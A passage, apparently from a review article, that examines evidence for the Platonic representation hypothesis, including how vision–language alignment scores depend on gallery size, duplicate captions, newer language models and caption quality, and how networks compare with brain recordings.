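Here $u^A_i$ lists the inputs' positions along direction *i* of model A, scaled to length 1, and $w^A_i$ is a weight proportional to the variance in that direction. Because the weights multiply, high-variance directions dominate the score. The first three directions accounted for 27% of the variance in one model and 31% in the other, but 80% of the CKA weight. Adding all the remaining directions lowered CKA by only 0.01.

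The smaller directions are unlikely to be just noise peculiar to each model, because models of the same modality agree on this finer structure. When Koepke and colleagues added the smaller directions, RSA fell by only 0.02 between two vision models and by 0.003 between two language models. They also show that each model's distances come closer to its own full set of distances as directions are added, but this is much weaker evidence. It would happen even if the smaller directions were noise, since a model with all its directions restored must match itself.

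Vision and language models share more than three directions. Herbst and colleagues also compressed the vectors but used the neighbor score, which collapsed under very strong compression. Language-model vectors needed about 100 of their 1,536 to 5,120 directions to keep most of the agreement. The results are compatible because the measures differ. Three directions may be enough to rank most pairs of images roughly by similarity, but picking out an image's ten nearest neighbors takes finer distinctions. The smaller directions probably mix shared and unshared structure, which helps the models agree on close neighbors but disturbs the order of distances between unlike things.

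### Missing information or different organization

Koepke and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference in organization. They borrow the term *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species lives in its own perceptual world. On this view, vision and language models both represent the details of a scene but weight them differently. A vision model might group two cars because they face the same way, while a language model might group them because they are the same make. The plateau in the caption tests supports this reading, as does the fact that Gemini wrote the captions from the images alone, so they should contain little that the images lack.

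The gap may instead still be mostly due to missing information. Even 500 words leave out most of a photograph's texture and exact layout, which vision models receive and language models do not. Vision models would then agree with one another on fine structure that language models could not match. The analysis by directions shows this pattern, so it does not distinguish between the two explanations. Huh and colleagues expected missing information to limit alignment in this way, so this explanation would be compatible with their hypothesis.

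Part of the gap clearly comes from missing or noisy information, since better test data roughly doubled the score in the video study. The rest seems more likely to come from a difference in organization, though the averaging of caption vectors makes this uncertain. A useful further test would be to give two language models separately written descriptions of the same images. If their agreement fell to the level of image-text pairs, differences in what the descriptions mention, and how, would be enough to explain the gap. If it stayed close to the same-modality ceiling, the case for different organization would be much stronger.

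## How the score depends on the test data

The gallery is the set of inputs from which an input's nearest neighbors are drawn. Most of the neighbor scores above come from galleries of about 1,024 captioned images. Two models may agree on an image's neighbors in a gallery this small but disagree in a gallery of a million images.

### Neighbors in a sparse gallery

Suppose the query is a photograph of a car and the gallery contains only one other car. The vision model picks it because the two pictures look alike, and the language model picks it because both captions mention a car. The models agree mainly because neither has a better option. With thousands of cars to choose from, the vision model might pick one photographed from the same angle and the language model one of the same make, so they would no longer agree.

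To check whether nearest neighbors in the original test data are that distant, Koepke and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each query and its nearest neighbor. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In DINOv2-base, it averaged 0.80 among 1,024 Wikipedia images and 0.91 among a million. For captions in OpenLLaMA-3B, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76. So in the small gallery, a caption's nearest neighbor in the language model is often not very close.

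### From 1,024 items to 15 million

To see what this does to the alignment score, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery around them. They went up to a million pairs from English Wikipedia, then to 15 million from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web. Copies of the same picture would create easy matches, so they first removed images with nearly identical digital fingerprints and captions that repeated word for word. ("Coat of arms" alone had appeared 2,716 times.)

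| Neighbors compared | Score, 1,024 items | Score, 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1% of the gallery | 0.135 | about the same |

In the small gallery, 1% is ten neighbors, so the last two rows start from the same score. In the large gallery, 1% is 150,000 neighbors. The two models agree on which 150,000 items are closest to a query about as well as in the small gallery, but on average they share less than 1% of the ten closest.

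With one neighbor, the image-text score fell about fiftyfold as the gallery grew to a million. The measure doesn't force such a large drop, because the score fell much less for pairs of models that process the same kind of input. It stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. These are easy comparisons, since each pair shares a training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP don't share one and agreed less, but their score still fell by no more than half.

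Koepke and colleagues tested several other explanations. They had used the small gallery to choose which layers to compare, so they repeated the layer search at each size up to a million. They also replaced the Wikipedia captions with 500-word descriptions by Gemini. In both cases the score still fell as the gallery grew. It also fell with larger versions of both models, with language models from the Gemma and Mistral families, and even with the caption-trained CLIP as the vision model. The score fell in the same way when they compared a video model and an audio model, each with a language model, in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

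The remaining agreement is still far above chance. Ten neighbors out of 15 million give a chance level of about 0.0000007, so 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance. (Koepke and colleagues give a ratio of about 800, which fits a gallery of a million.) If the models agreed only on which equally large category each input belongs to, as in the earlier example with 16 categories, a score of 0.135 in the small gallery would require about 14 categories, and 0.008 in the large one about 12,000. The shared structure is therefore finer than a handful of broad topics, at least for some inputs. But this calculation probably overstates the agreement, because most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues inspected in the large galleries were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

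### The advantage of stronger language models

The case for convergence depends more on whether better language models still score higher in a large gallery. Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison between DINOv2 and a range of language models using a gallery of a million Wikipedia pairs. With ten neighbors, the gap between strong and weak language models narrowed and the upward trend disappeared. With 10,000 neighbors, or 1% of the gallery, the trend returned and largely matched the original.

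Ten neighbors among 1,024 is also about 1%, so the trend that Huh and colleagues found is in agreement about which 1% of a collection is most similar to a given item. In a collection of a million pictures, the 1% most similar to a photograph of a church would be 10,000 pictures, perhaps mostly of other churches and old buildings. Better language models agree more with DINOv2 about the most similar 1%, but there is no sign yet that they agree more about which few churches are most alike.

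This also affects the Aristotelian hypothesis of Gröger and colleagues. Their neighborhoods contained at least about 1% of the gallery, so they were local only in comparison with CKA. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the local agreement, which survived calibration, and the global agreement, which mostly did not, both reflect the same coarse overlap.

The missing trend at ten neighbors is weaker evidence than the fall in the score. With 1,024 queries and ten neighbors each, a score of 0.01 corresponds to only about 100 matches, and chance would typically move that number by ten or more. If one language model's agreement with DINOv2 were 50% higher than another's, the difference would probably show, but a 10% difference could easily get lost. The experiment therefore rules out a strong trend at the fine scale more convincingly than a weak one. More queries would settle this, and the size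 of the gallery doesn't limit how many can be used.

A different test, which does not enlarge the gallery, also suggests that the agreement is mostly coarse. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), co-written by Phillip Isola, one of the four researchers who proposed the Platonic hypothesis, objects that Koepke and colleagues did not compare coarse and fine structure under equal conditions. To make that comparison, the paper groups the items into clusters and measures alignment separately between the cluster centers and among the items inside each cluster. Alignment between centers was substantially stronger across datasets and models. Both sides of the debate have therefore produced evidence that the agreement is mostly coarse, and gallery size does not explain the newer result.

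### Counting the items that cross the boundary

Shi and colleagues accept that the score collapses but argue that the collapse comes at least partly from a change of scale. They start with a single query and a boundary around its *k* nearest neighbors in model A. Model B places the same items at somewhat different distances, so some move out across the boundary and others move in to replace them. The score drops by exactly the share of neighbors replaced.

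Usually only items near the boundary are at risk. An item just inside it needs a small change in distance to end up outside, while items far away would have to move a long way to get in. To predict the number of replacements, choose a cutoff distance in model B at which the expected number of items moving out equals the expected number moving in, and call that number *κ*. Then

$$\text{expected score for the query} \approx 1-\frac{\kappa}{k}$$

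Shi and colleagues prove that if the gallery items are independent draws from the same source, the expected number of replacements differs from *κ* by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. Stretching the distances in either model does not change *κ* as long as their order stays the same.

When the gallery grows and *k* stays at 10, the ten nearest items are much closer to the query, so the boundary moves closer too. A disagreement between the models can then be large relative to the boundary's distance from the query, even if it was small before.

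In an invented example, model A places a gallery of 1,000 items at distances from the query of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the tenth neighbor is at distance 10. Model B uses the same distances but adds a random amount between 0 and 4 to each. The gallery then grows tenfold at each step, with the items packed more densely and the models unchanged.

| Gallery | Distance of tenth neighbor, model A | Approximate score, *k* = 10 | Approximate score, *k* = 1% |
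|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.95 |

Both columns of scores correctly describe the same two models. The models agree well on which points lie within 10 units of the query but poorly on which points lie within 0.01 units.

The score falls in the example because the disagreement stays the same size however close the items are. Shi and colleagues conjecture that if the disagreement shrinks in proportion to the distance between items, the score levels off somewhere between 0 and 1, and if it shrinks faster, the score rises toward 1. They have a rough derivation of these cases but no proof.

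### Tests on growing sets of photographs

Shi and colleagues measured the neighbor score on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs from COCO, each with one caption, using layers halfway through each model. They compared three kinds of pairs with ten neighbors:

| Pairs of models | Change in score per doubling of the gallery |
|---|---|
| Pythia models that differ only in random seed | about −1% |
| Different vision models | −14% |
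| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
| Unrelated models (chance) | −50% |

The percentages are converted from the study's median slopes. For the image-text pairs, the median score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 over the whole range. The different vision models lost far less, but still more than half of their agreement, so the stability that Koepke and colleagues found in same-modality pairs depends partly on how similar the models are.

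The scores depended mostly on the number of neighbors compared, *k*, as a share of the gallery. When that share was the same, median scores with 100 neighbors were within 4% of those with ten. With one neighbor, the differences were as large as 19%. In a follow-up, Shi and colleagues replaced the language models with sentence encoders, a type of embedding model. They set in advance how closely the effects of a larger *k* and a larger gallery had to cancel out, and all 15 pairs met that standard. Herbst and colleagues likewise found that scores on detailed image descriptions were fairly stable with one neighbor among 102 items, five among 512 and ten among 1,024, which are all shares of about 1%.

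Some of this stability means little, because any two models would get nearly the same score with 100 neighbors among 256 photographs. That many neighbors is 39% of the gallery, and the image-text pairs scored only 1.10 times chance at that setting.

The crossing argument also worked less well as a forecast than as an explanation. Shi and colleagues planned to test whether it could predict scores at new gallery sizes better than two simpler rules, but they never ran the test because every method they tried for estimating the disagreement between models failed a preliminary check on artificial data. In an informal comparison, the argument correctly predicted which pairs would lose agreement and which would stay flat, but for image-text pairs it predicted a fall of about 15% per doubling, when the actual fall was 33%. This is presumably one reason they say that scale explains the collapse "at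 least partly".

Choosing other layers changes the level of the score much more than its tendency to fall as the gallery grows. Using the last layer of each vision model instead of the middle one raised the median image-text score among 1,024 photographs from 0.043 to 0.144, but the score still fell by about a quarter with each doubling of the gallery.

### Where the two sides agree

The two groups disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the image-text score drops sharply when *k* is fixed but stays stable when *k* grows with the gallery, and that same-modality pairs hold up better. Koepke and colleagues themselves say that a fixed *k* becomes a more fine-grained measure as the gallery grows, which is also the main point of Shi and colleagues' reply.

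Koepke and colleagues hold that models converge to the same representation only if they agree on fine structure, which is the kind of agreement that disappears. Shi and colleagues instead argue that the two kinds of score measure different things, so a pair of models can pass one test and fail the other without contradiction.

The reply is right that a score of 0.008 among 15 million items doesn't show that the original 0.135 was a mistake, since the score can fall when the scale changes. But the low score at the new scale is still a finding about the models, and it counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. If vision and language models shared their fine structure, their scores would have dropped no more than those of the two OpenLLaMA models.

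As Shi and colleagues propose, the useful next step is to measure the trend with the number of neighbors set to several different shares of the gallery. Koepke and colleagues report it for a gallery of a million items at ten neighbors and at 10,000. The advantage of stronger language models fades somewhere between the two. Finding that point would show how fine-grained the structure is that models are converging on.

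### Several captions for one image

In the original test data, each image has exactly one caption. Real collections don't always match images and captions one to one. Before Koepke and colleagues removed duplicates from the Wikipedia data, about a quarter of the images had more than one caption and 7% of the captions belonged to more than one image.

To test how much this matters, they used CycleReward, a dataset with 12 computer-generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real photograph. They started with one image per prompt and one caption per photograph, then added the rest one at a time.

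| | Neighbor score, *k* = 10 | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding images per prompt | 0.119 → 0.012 | 0.63 to 0.66 throughout | 0.56 to 0.59 throughout |
| Adding captions per photograph | 0.110 → 0.008 | 0.47 to 0.50 throughout | 0.37 to 0.40 throughout |

The neighbor score drops at least tenfold because images made from the same prompt can fill each other's neighbor lists. For example, if an image was made from the prompt "a red bicycle against a wall", 11 other images share that prompt, enough to fill all ten places in its list. The language model has only one vector for the prompt, and an item can't be its own neighbor, so the prompt's neighbor list consists of other prompts. When images from the same prompt fill the image's list, the two lists have nothing in common, and the models could score zero even if they agreed perfectly on which prompts are similar.

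Koepke and colleagues therefore treat this result as a limit of the measure, not as evidence against convergence. The flat CKA and RSA scores fit that reading but only weakly support it, because neither measure could have changed much. With a thousand prompts and 12 images for each, fewer than one pair of images in a thousand would share a prompt.

Setting *k* to 1% of the gallery doesn't solve the problem, since that score fell too. The score stayed stable as the researchers added images or captions when they fixed a distance around each query instead of a number of neighbors. Each model's neighbors are then all the items within that distance, and siblings count as a single item. The score is the number of neighbors the two models share, divided by the number that appear in either model's list.

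The same problem may account for a little of the drop in the score in large galleries. Even after exact copies are removed, many Wikipedia captions differ only in the name of a town, though they are paired with photographs that look nothing alike. These captions are much more crowded together in the language model's representation than their photographs are in the vision model's, which lowers the score for reasons that have little to do with how the models organize the world. This is probably not the main cause, because Gemini's 500-word descriptions should have distinguished most of those photographs, and the score fell with them too.

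## What happened when newer language models were added

Language models have improved greatly since Huh and colleagues drew their trend line in 2024. If better language models align more closely with vision models, newer ones should score higher than older ones. Koepke and colleagues ran the largest test of this prediction and concluded that alignment has leveled off. Their evidence is mixed, because the statistic they rely on most cannot distinguish a trend that has stopped from one that continues at a lower level.

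### The old trend line applied to 36 other models

The test covers 55 language models from 13 families. Nineteen come from Huh and colleagues' two analyses. The other 36 are mostly newer models, such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, but they also include Llama 2, which is older than some of the original 19. Six of the 36 are DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. DeepSeek made these by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the reasoning of its larger model R1, so they aren't independent of those families.

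The rest of the set-up follows the original experiment, with the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, ten neighbors and a layer search. The vision models are four sizes of DINOv2. For each DINOv2 model and each of six benchmarks, Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the original 19 models. They then used the line to predict the alignment scores of the other 36 from their benchmark results. To measure how well this worked, they calculated

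$$R^2_{\text{new}}=1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is a newer model's actual alignment score, $\hat a_i$ is the score the line predicts, and $\bar a$ is the average score of the newer models. Perfect predictions give 1. A value of 0 means that the line predicts no better than guessing the average score for every newer model, and a negative value means that it predicts worse. Negative values are possible because the line was not fitted to the newer models. They cannot occur for the 19 models used to fit the line, because the fitting procedure could have chosen a flat line at their average.

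These are the results for the 36 models, averaged over the four DINOv2 sizes. The RSA and CKA scores are calibrated against shuffled captions.

| Measure of competence | Neighbor score | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| HellaSwag | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| ARC | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| MMLU | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
| GSM8K | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

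The line fitted to the original models still has some predictive value for the neighbor score on the two benchmarks closest to text prediction, but none on the other four. For RSA and CKA, it has no predictive value on any of the six. The CKA results matter least, because competence explained little of the variation in CKA even among the original models.

### Three trends with the same R²

A negative R² shows that the line predicted badly, but it doesn't show that alignment stopped rising. In the made-up examples below, the old line predicts scores of 0.16, 0.17 and 0.18 for three newer models, listed from least to most competent.

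| | Least competent | Middle | Most competent | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the old line | 0.160 | 0.170 | 0.180 | |
| Case 1: same slope, lower level | 0.150 | 0.160 | 0.170 | −0.50 |
| Case 2: no slope | 0.178 | 0.154 | 0.178 | −0.52 |
| Case 3: falling | 0.214 | 0.170 | 0.126 | −0.51 |

In case 1, alignment rises with competence as fast as it did among the old models, but every score is 0.01 below the old trend. The squared errors add up to 0.0003 and the squared distances from the average add up to 0.0002, so R² is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The other two cases give almost the same R², although alignment doesn't rise in one and drops steeply in the other.

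The formula can be rewritten to show why:

$$R^2_{\text{new}}=1-\frac{b^2+s_e^2}{s_a^2}$$

The average error is $b$, the variance of the errors around that average is $s_e^2$, and the variance of the actual scores is $s_a^2$. A uniform shift makes $b$ large, while a change of slope mainly makes $s_e^2$ large. Both lower R², which depends on the sum $b^2 + s_e^2$ relative to $s_a^2$.

R² also depends heavily on the denominator. If the line's errors stay the same but the models' scores are only half as spread out, the fraction is four times as large, and an R² of −0.58 becomes about −5.3. This probably explains a discrepancy within the first version of the study. In the main text, Koepke and colleagues gave a range of −8.6 to −3.7 in a passage on models that beat Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark. The appendix has the less negative values in the table above, which cover all 36 models. Strong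 models are likely to have similar alignment scores, and this alone would lower R².

Developers may train newer models on more code, mathematics or machine-written text, which could plausibly lower a whole family's alignment with vision models by a similar amount at every size. The pooled points would then look flat even if alignment rose with size within every family. Koepke and colleagues do not report slopes within families.

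### The evidence for a plateau

The evidence for a plateau therefore comes from the plots and from smoothed curves, not from R². In the plots, newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original 19, do not have higher neighbor scores than it does. Koepke and colleagues also fitted curves to all 55 models using LOWESS, which fits a separate line around each level of competence, based mainly on nearby models, so the overall curve can bend. These curves flatten over the range of the newer models on every benchmark and for all four sizes of DINOv2.

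The smoothed curves are better evidence than R² because they show the shape of the relationship. But Koepke and colleagues fitted them to the RSA and CKA scores, not to the neighbor score, which had the clearest original trend. The curves also pool all the model families, so they can't rule out the uniform shift.

A benchmark is a better test of whether the trend continues when more of the newer models outperform the original sample on it. In the published plots, Llama-3.1-70B is the only one of the 36 that beats Llama-3-70B on Wikitext or HellaSwag. The positive R² on these two benchmarks therefore shows that the old relationship roughly holds for other families at levels of competence the original sample already covered, but not that it continues among stronger models. This is still a useful replication, since the original trend came from so few families.

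On the other benchmarks, more of the newer models score higher than Llama-3-70B: four on MMLU, seven on LogiQA2, eight on ARC and 14 on GSM8K. GSM8K is a poor test because most of the original models scored close to zero on it and the original line fitted them badly. ARC is the most informative of the six benchmarks. The original line accounted for 70% of the variation in the original models' neighbor scores, and the eight newer models beyond its range do not have the higher alignment it predicts.

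Benchmark ceilings are unlikely to have caused the plateau. If strong models' alignment had kept rising while their benchmark scores bunched near the maximum, the trend would look steeper at the right-hand end, not flatter.

Errors in the benchmark scores are a bigger concern. Koepke and colleagues ran all the benchmarks with the default settings of a standard testing program, and some results are implausible. Qwen3-32B has a lower GSM8K score than Qwen3-1.7B, a model about a twentieth of its size. GPT-OSS, with 20 billion parameters, is among the six weakest models on HellaSwag, close to the small BLOOMZ models. This is probably because newer models need a particular prompt format or write their answers in a form the program can't parse. Random errors like these make any trend look flatter. If a fifth of the variation in measured competence were error, the slope would shrink by about a fifth.

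Among the original models, those that were better at mathematics were usually better at predicting text, so a line based on GSM8K could partly reflect the effect of text prediction. Training aimed at reasoning has also weakened the link between the two abilities in the newer models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, is third from the bottom on Wikitext but beats LLaMA-65B and Llama-2-70B on GSM8K. The safest conclusion is that getting better at mathematics or logic doesn't by itself bring a language model closer to DINOv2. It's unclear whether getting better at predicting text still does, because hardly any model in the sample is better at it than Llama-3-70B.

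### Base models and post-trained models

Many of the newer models have had post-training. After learning to predict text, they learned to follow instructions or to reason at length. Post-training might change a model's representations and so account for the failure of the old line. To check this, Koepke and colleagues separated the newer models that had only learned to predict text, known as base models, from the post-trained ones:

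| Measure of competence | 36 newer models | 25 base models | 20 post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| HellaSwag | 0.30 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| ARC | −0.58 | −1.34 | −3.61 |
| MMLU | −0.66 | −1.80 | −4.55 |
| LogiQA2 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −12.54 |
| GSM8K | −1.75 | −5.11 | −11.01 |

On Wikitext and HellaSwag, R² is positive for the newer models as a whole but negative for both subsets. This is possible because R² for the pooled models also depends on how well the line predicts the difference between the subsets. Suppose three models score 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11, three others score 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17, and the line's predictions are 0.01 too high for all six. Within each group R² is −0.5, as in case 1. For all six together it is about 0.90, because the scores vary much more and the line correctly predicts that the second group scores higher than the first.

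The positive values for Wikitext and HellaSwag may have arisen in the same way. If so, the old line separates weak models from strong ones but cannot be used to rank models of similar strength.

However, the subsets of 25 base and 20 post-trained models add up to 45, so they cannot simply be a split of the 36. At least nine places must belong to models outside the 36 or to models counted twice. Koepke and colleagues say they extended the original set with 25 base and 20 post-trained models for this check, but they list only the 36. The columns are therefore not strictly comparable, and the extra models could account for part of the difference between them.

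Koepke and colleagues conclude that post-training is not responsible, because the old line also fails for base models alone. This is reasonable for the line itself, although the base-model values on Wikitext and HellaSwag are close to zero. They also write that the gap between base and post-trained models "has no consistent sign", but in their table the post-trained models have the lower value on all six benchmarks. Post-training may therefore make the predictions worse without being the only cause, though a smaller spread of scores among the post-trained models could also explain the pattern.

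### When the other model is the bottleneck

Huh and colleagues expected vision and language models to become more alike as both improve, but the trend check improves only the language models. All four vision models are from the 2023 DINOv2 family and share a training method. If a pair's alignment depends on the weaker model, better language models will eventually stop increasing it. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed encoder can limit alignment, and leave scaling both models to future work. They note that the plateau appears with every DINOv2 model, including the largest. This makes encoder size a less likely cause, but the comparison doesn't include encoders with different training data or methods.

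Results on video show that a weak encoder can hide a trend. Gröger and colleagues compared four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model, with the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The VideoMAE models had extra training on Kinetics, a collection of clips of human actions. With the two larger video models, the neighbor score rose clearly as the language models became stronger. With the two smaller ones, it stayed low for every language model. Versions without the extra training gave similar results, as did image models applied to single frames. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with any of the video models.

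All the language models in that comparison came from the original three families, so the rise doesn't show that newer language models keep improving on video. But someone who tested only the small video models would have concluded that language competence makes no difference.

Koepke and colleagues also tested video and sound, in an experiment they describe as narrower than the one on images. They paired language models with the video model VideoMAE-v2 and with Dasheng, a model trained on audio, and measured each pair's alignment on about 1,000 captioned clips. As the language models improved, alignment with the video model rose slightly, while alignment with the audio model barely changed. They suggest that the audio captions were too terse for a better language model to make a difference. But they tested only one encoder for each kind of data, so a limit in the encoder would explain the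 results equally well.

### Cleaner captions and replies to the criticism

Poor captions could also explain the plateau for images. The trend check used the original Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. Even language models' representations align less with one another on these captions. If a caption contains little information about its picture, a stronger language model can't extract any more from it.

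Herbst and colleagues tested this idea by comparing their 21 language models with DINOv3 on several sets of captions. They correlated MMLU results with the neighbor score on each set:

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, cut to about 10% of the length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

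The paper concludes that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. Summarizing the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length barely lowered the correlation, which suggests that length matters less than quality. Calibration did not change the result for the full DOCCI captions.

The differences between the datasets are less certain than they appear from the p-values. With 21 models, the 95% interval is about 0.32 to 0.85 for the DOCCI correlation and about 0.03 to 0.74 for the Wikipedia one, even assuming the models are independent. DOCCI also has different photographs, so the captions may not be the only reason for its stronger trend. Scoring the same photographs with both clean and deliberately noisy captions would separate the two explanations.

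A positive correlation also doesn't rule out a plateau. The 21 models include weak, older ones such as BLOOMZ, and a curve that rises then levels off still gives a positive correlation. Koepke and colleagues asked whether alignment keeps rising beyond the best of the old models, while Herbst and colleagues asked whether competence and alignment are correlated across the whole range, so both could be right. Running the 36 newer models on DOCCI would show whether the plateau is specific to the Wikipedia captions.

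The paper by Herbst and colleagues is the closest thing to a published reply to the trend check. Huh and his co-authors do not appear to have answered the check directly. Phillip Isola, one of the four, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that half the research community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong, and that he and his colleagues "were happy with that response." That January interview came out before the first version of the critique by Koepke and colleagues, who thank Isola in the revised version's acknowledgments for discussing their disagreements openly. The objection in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, which Isola co-wrote, doesn't concern the trend among newer models.

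### Small but capable models, and closed ones

Many of the newer models are more competent than the best of the old ones, but smaller. On ARC, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B beat Llama-3-70B despite having far fewer parameters. If alignment depends partly on size, such models would fall below a line that predicts alignment from competence, even if alignment had not leveled off. Balestriero and LeCun's training experiments count against this explanation, because larger text encoders did not align better. But those encoders were much smaller than any of these models except Gemma-3-270M.

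Size and competence rose together in the original 19 models, so the 55 models are a better sample for separating the two. It would be simple to add to the trend check a partial correlation between size and alignment, with competence held fixed.

The sample also leaves out the strongest models, because computing an alignment score requires the vectors inside the network, which researchers can get only if the developer releases the weights. The largest models in the trend check have about 70 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2025. Leading commercial systems are closed, so outsiders can't tell whether the plateau extends to them. A developer could easily run the test on its own models, since it takes only 1,024 captions.

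### World models

Another recent experiment applies the hypothesis to world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained several world models on simulated tasks such as navigating a maze, pushing a block and moving a rope. In each model, a fixed vision encoder turned the video frames into vectors, and a six-layer predictor learned to predict the next frame's vectors. The encoders were SigLIP, MAE, a ResNet and four sizes of DINOv2.

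The researchers used the neighbor score to compare the predictors with a reference model, the predictor built on the smallest DINOv2 after ten rounds of training. In most tasks, the predictors built on SigLIP and MAE became more similar to the reference over those ten rounds. The one built on the ResNet stayed the least similar. Alignment usually dropped when the predictor first transformed the encoders' vectors, then often recovered during training, so it was not simply inherited from the encoders.

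This is some evidence that a shared task makes different networks more alike, but it is weak evidence about the effect of scale. Li and colleagues varied the size of the encoder but always gave the predictor six layers. A larger encoder also didn't reliably make a better world model. In the maze task, the world model built on the smallest DINOv2 led to success in every trial, while those built on the three larger ones led to success in 72 to 74% of trials. Similarity was also measured against a model built on the smallest encoder, which doesn't show whether large models resemble one another.

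When the researchers continued training to about 50 rounds, similarity to the reference rose slightly, leveled off or fell, depending on the case. So alignment doesn't always increase with training. But the reference was a snapshot from round ten, and a model can become less like that snapshot while becoming more like other models at the same stage of training. Comparing the models with one another at each stage would avoid this problem.

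### Plateau or reversal

Koepke and colleagues write that the alignment scores of the strongest models "seem to saturate or decrease." Saturation is compatible with the hypothesis, since it could mean that the captions, the vision model or the benchmark had reached a limit. It would be much harder to reconcile the hypothesis with a true decrease, in which more competent models align less.

To tell them apart, researchers could fit a line that is allowed to bend at the competence of the best old model, *c\**:

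$$a=\beta_0+\beta_1 c+\beta_2\max(c-c^*,0)+\varepsilon$$

Here *a* is alignment and *c* is competence. The slope is $\beta_1$ below *c\** and $\beta_1+\beta_2$ above it. If the old trend continues, $\beta_2$ is zero. In a plateau $\beta_1+\beta_2$ is zero, and in a reversal it is negative. Giving each family its own starting level would keep a uniform shift between families from looking like a plateau. Koepke and colleagues did not fit this regression. With only one to 14 language models above *c\**, depending on the benchmark, the second slope would be very uncertain.

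No published comparison clearly shows the trend reversing between weaker and stronger models, and the few reported declines don't establish a reversal. Han and colleagues saw a decline only when the training data was all reasoning text, and their models were all the same size. Shi and colleagues found that calibrated CKA fell with size in the LLaMA family, but they had only three models in that family, and the trend turned upward when they compared layers chosen in advance.

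The newer families would allow a better test. The sample includes five sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion. If alignment rises with size in both families but their larger models still score no higher than the old ones, the pooled plateau comes from differences between families. If alignment levels off or falls within each family, on clean captions and with a current vision model, that would be strong evidence against the prediction Huh and colleagues made in 2024.

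## Whether better models are more like brains

If good models become alike because they all model the same world, they might also become more like human and animal brains. Huh and colleagues cite growing similarity between networks and brains as evidence for their hypothesis. They argue that brains and networks face the same problem of extracting the structure behind images, text and sounds. Their evidence on brains comes from earlier work, such as a 2014 study in which Yamins and colleagues linked a network's skill at recognizing objects to how well it predicts activity in the visual cortex. Researchers have since tested hundreds of newer networks, and in many of these tests the similarity stops rising.

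### Predicting brain activity from a network

Researchers record brain activity while people or monkeys view images or listen to stories, then run the same material through a network. They record with electrodes in the brain, with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels, or with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head.

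The usual way to compare the two is to predict the recordings from the network's vectors. Let *X* hold the vectors, with one row per image, and let *Y* hold the recorded responses. Researchers look for the weights *W* that minimize

$$\|Y-XW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

The second term penalizes large weights, which reduces overfitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images left out of the fitting. The main alternative is RSA, which compares the network's pattern of distances between inputs with the brain's.

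A high prediction score is weaker evidence of a shared representation than a high RSA score, because the fitted weights can amplify features that hardly affect the network's own distances between inputs. A high prediction score shows that the network contains the information needed to predict the brain's responses, but the network may still arrange the inputs differently.

Noise in the recordings limits both kinds of score. If a share *r* of the variance in a voxel's responses comes from the stimulus and the rest is noise, even a perfect model's predictions can correlate with the recording only up to √*r*, the noise ceiling. If half the variance is noise, the ceiling is about 0.71. Averaging the responses to ten repetitions of each stimulus cuts the noise variance to a tenth and raises the ceiling to about 0.95. A correlation of 0.50 would be 71% of the first ceiling but only 52% of the second,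 so researchers often divide scores by the ceiling before judging them.

The ceiling is itself an estimate, often based on how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people watching three-second videos. It estimated a lower ceiling from pairs of people and a substantially higher one by comparing each person with the average of the other nine, which is less noisy. The best models matched or beat the lower ceiling in almost all visual areas when predicting brain activity, but they showed no such saturation under representational similarity analysis (RSA).

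### Object recognition and the visual cortex

Early results from Brain-Score, the project from which Huh and colleagues took their layer search, supported a link between competence and similarity to brains. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.92 with how well they predicted activity in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area involved in recognizing objects. The relationship was already weaker among the best networks.

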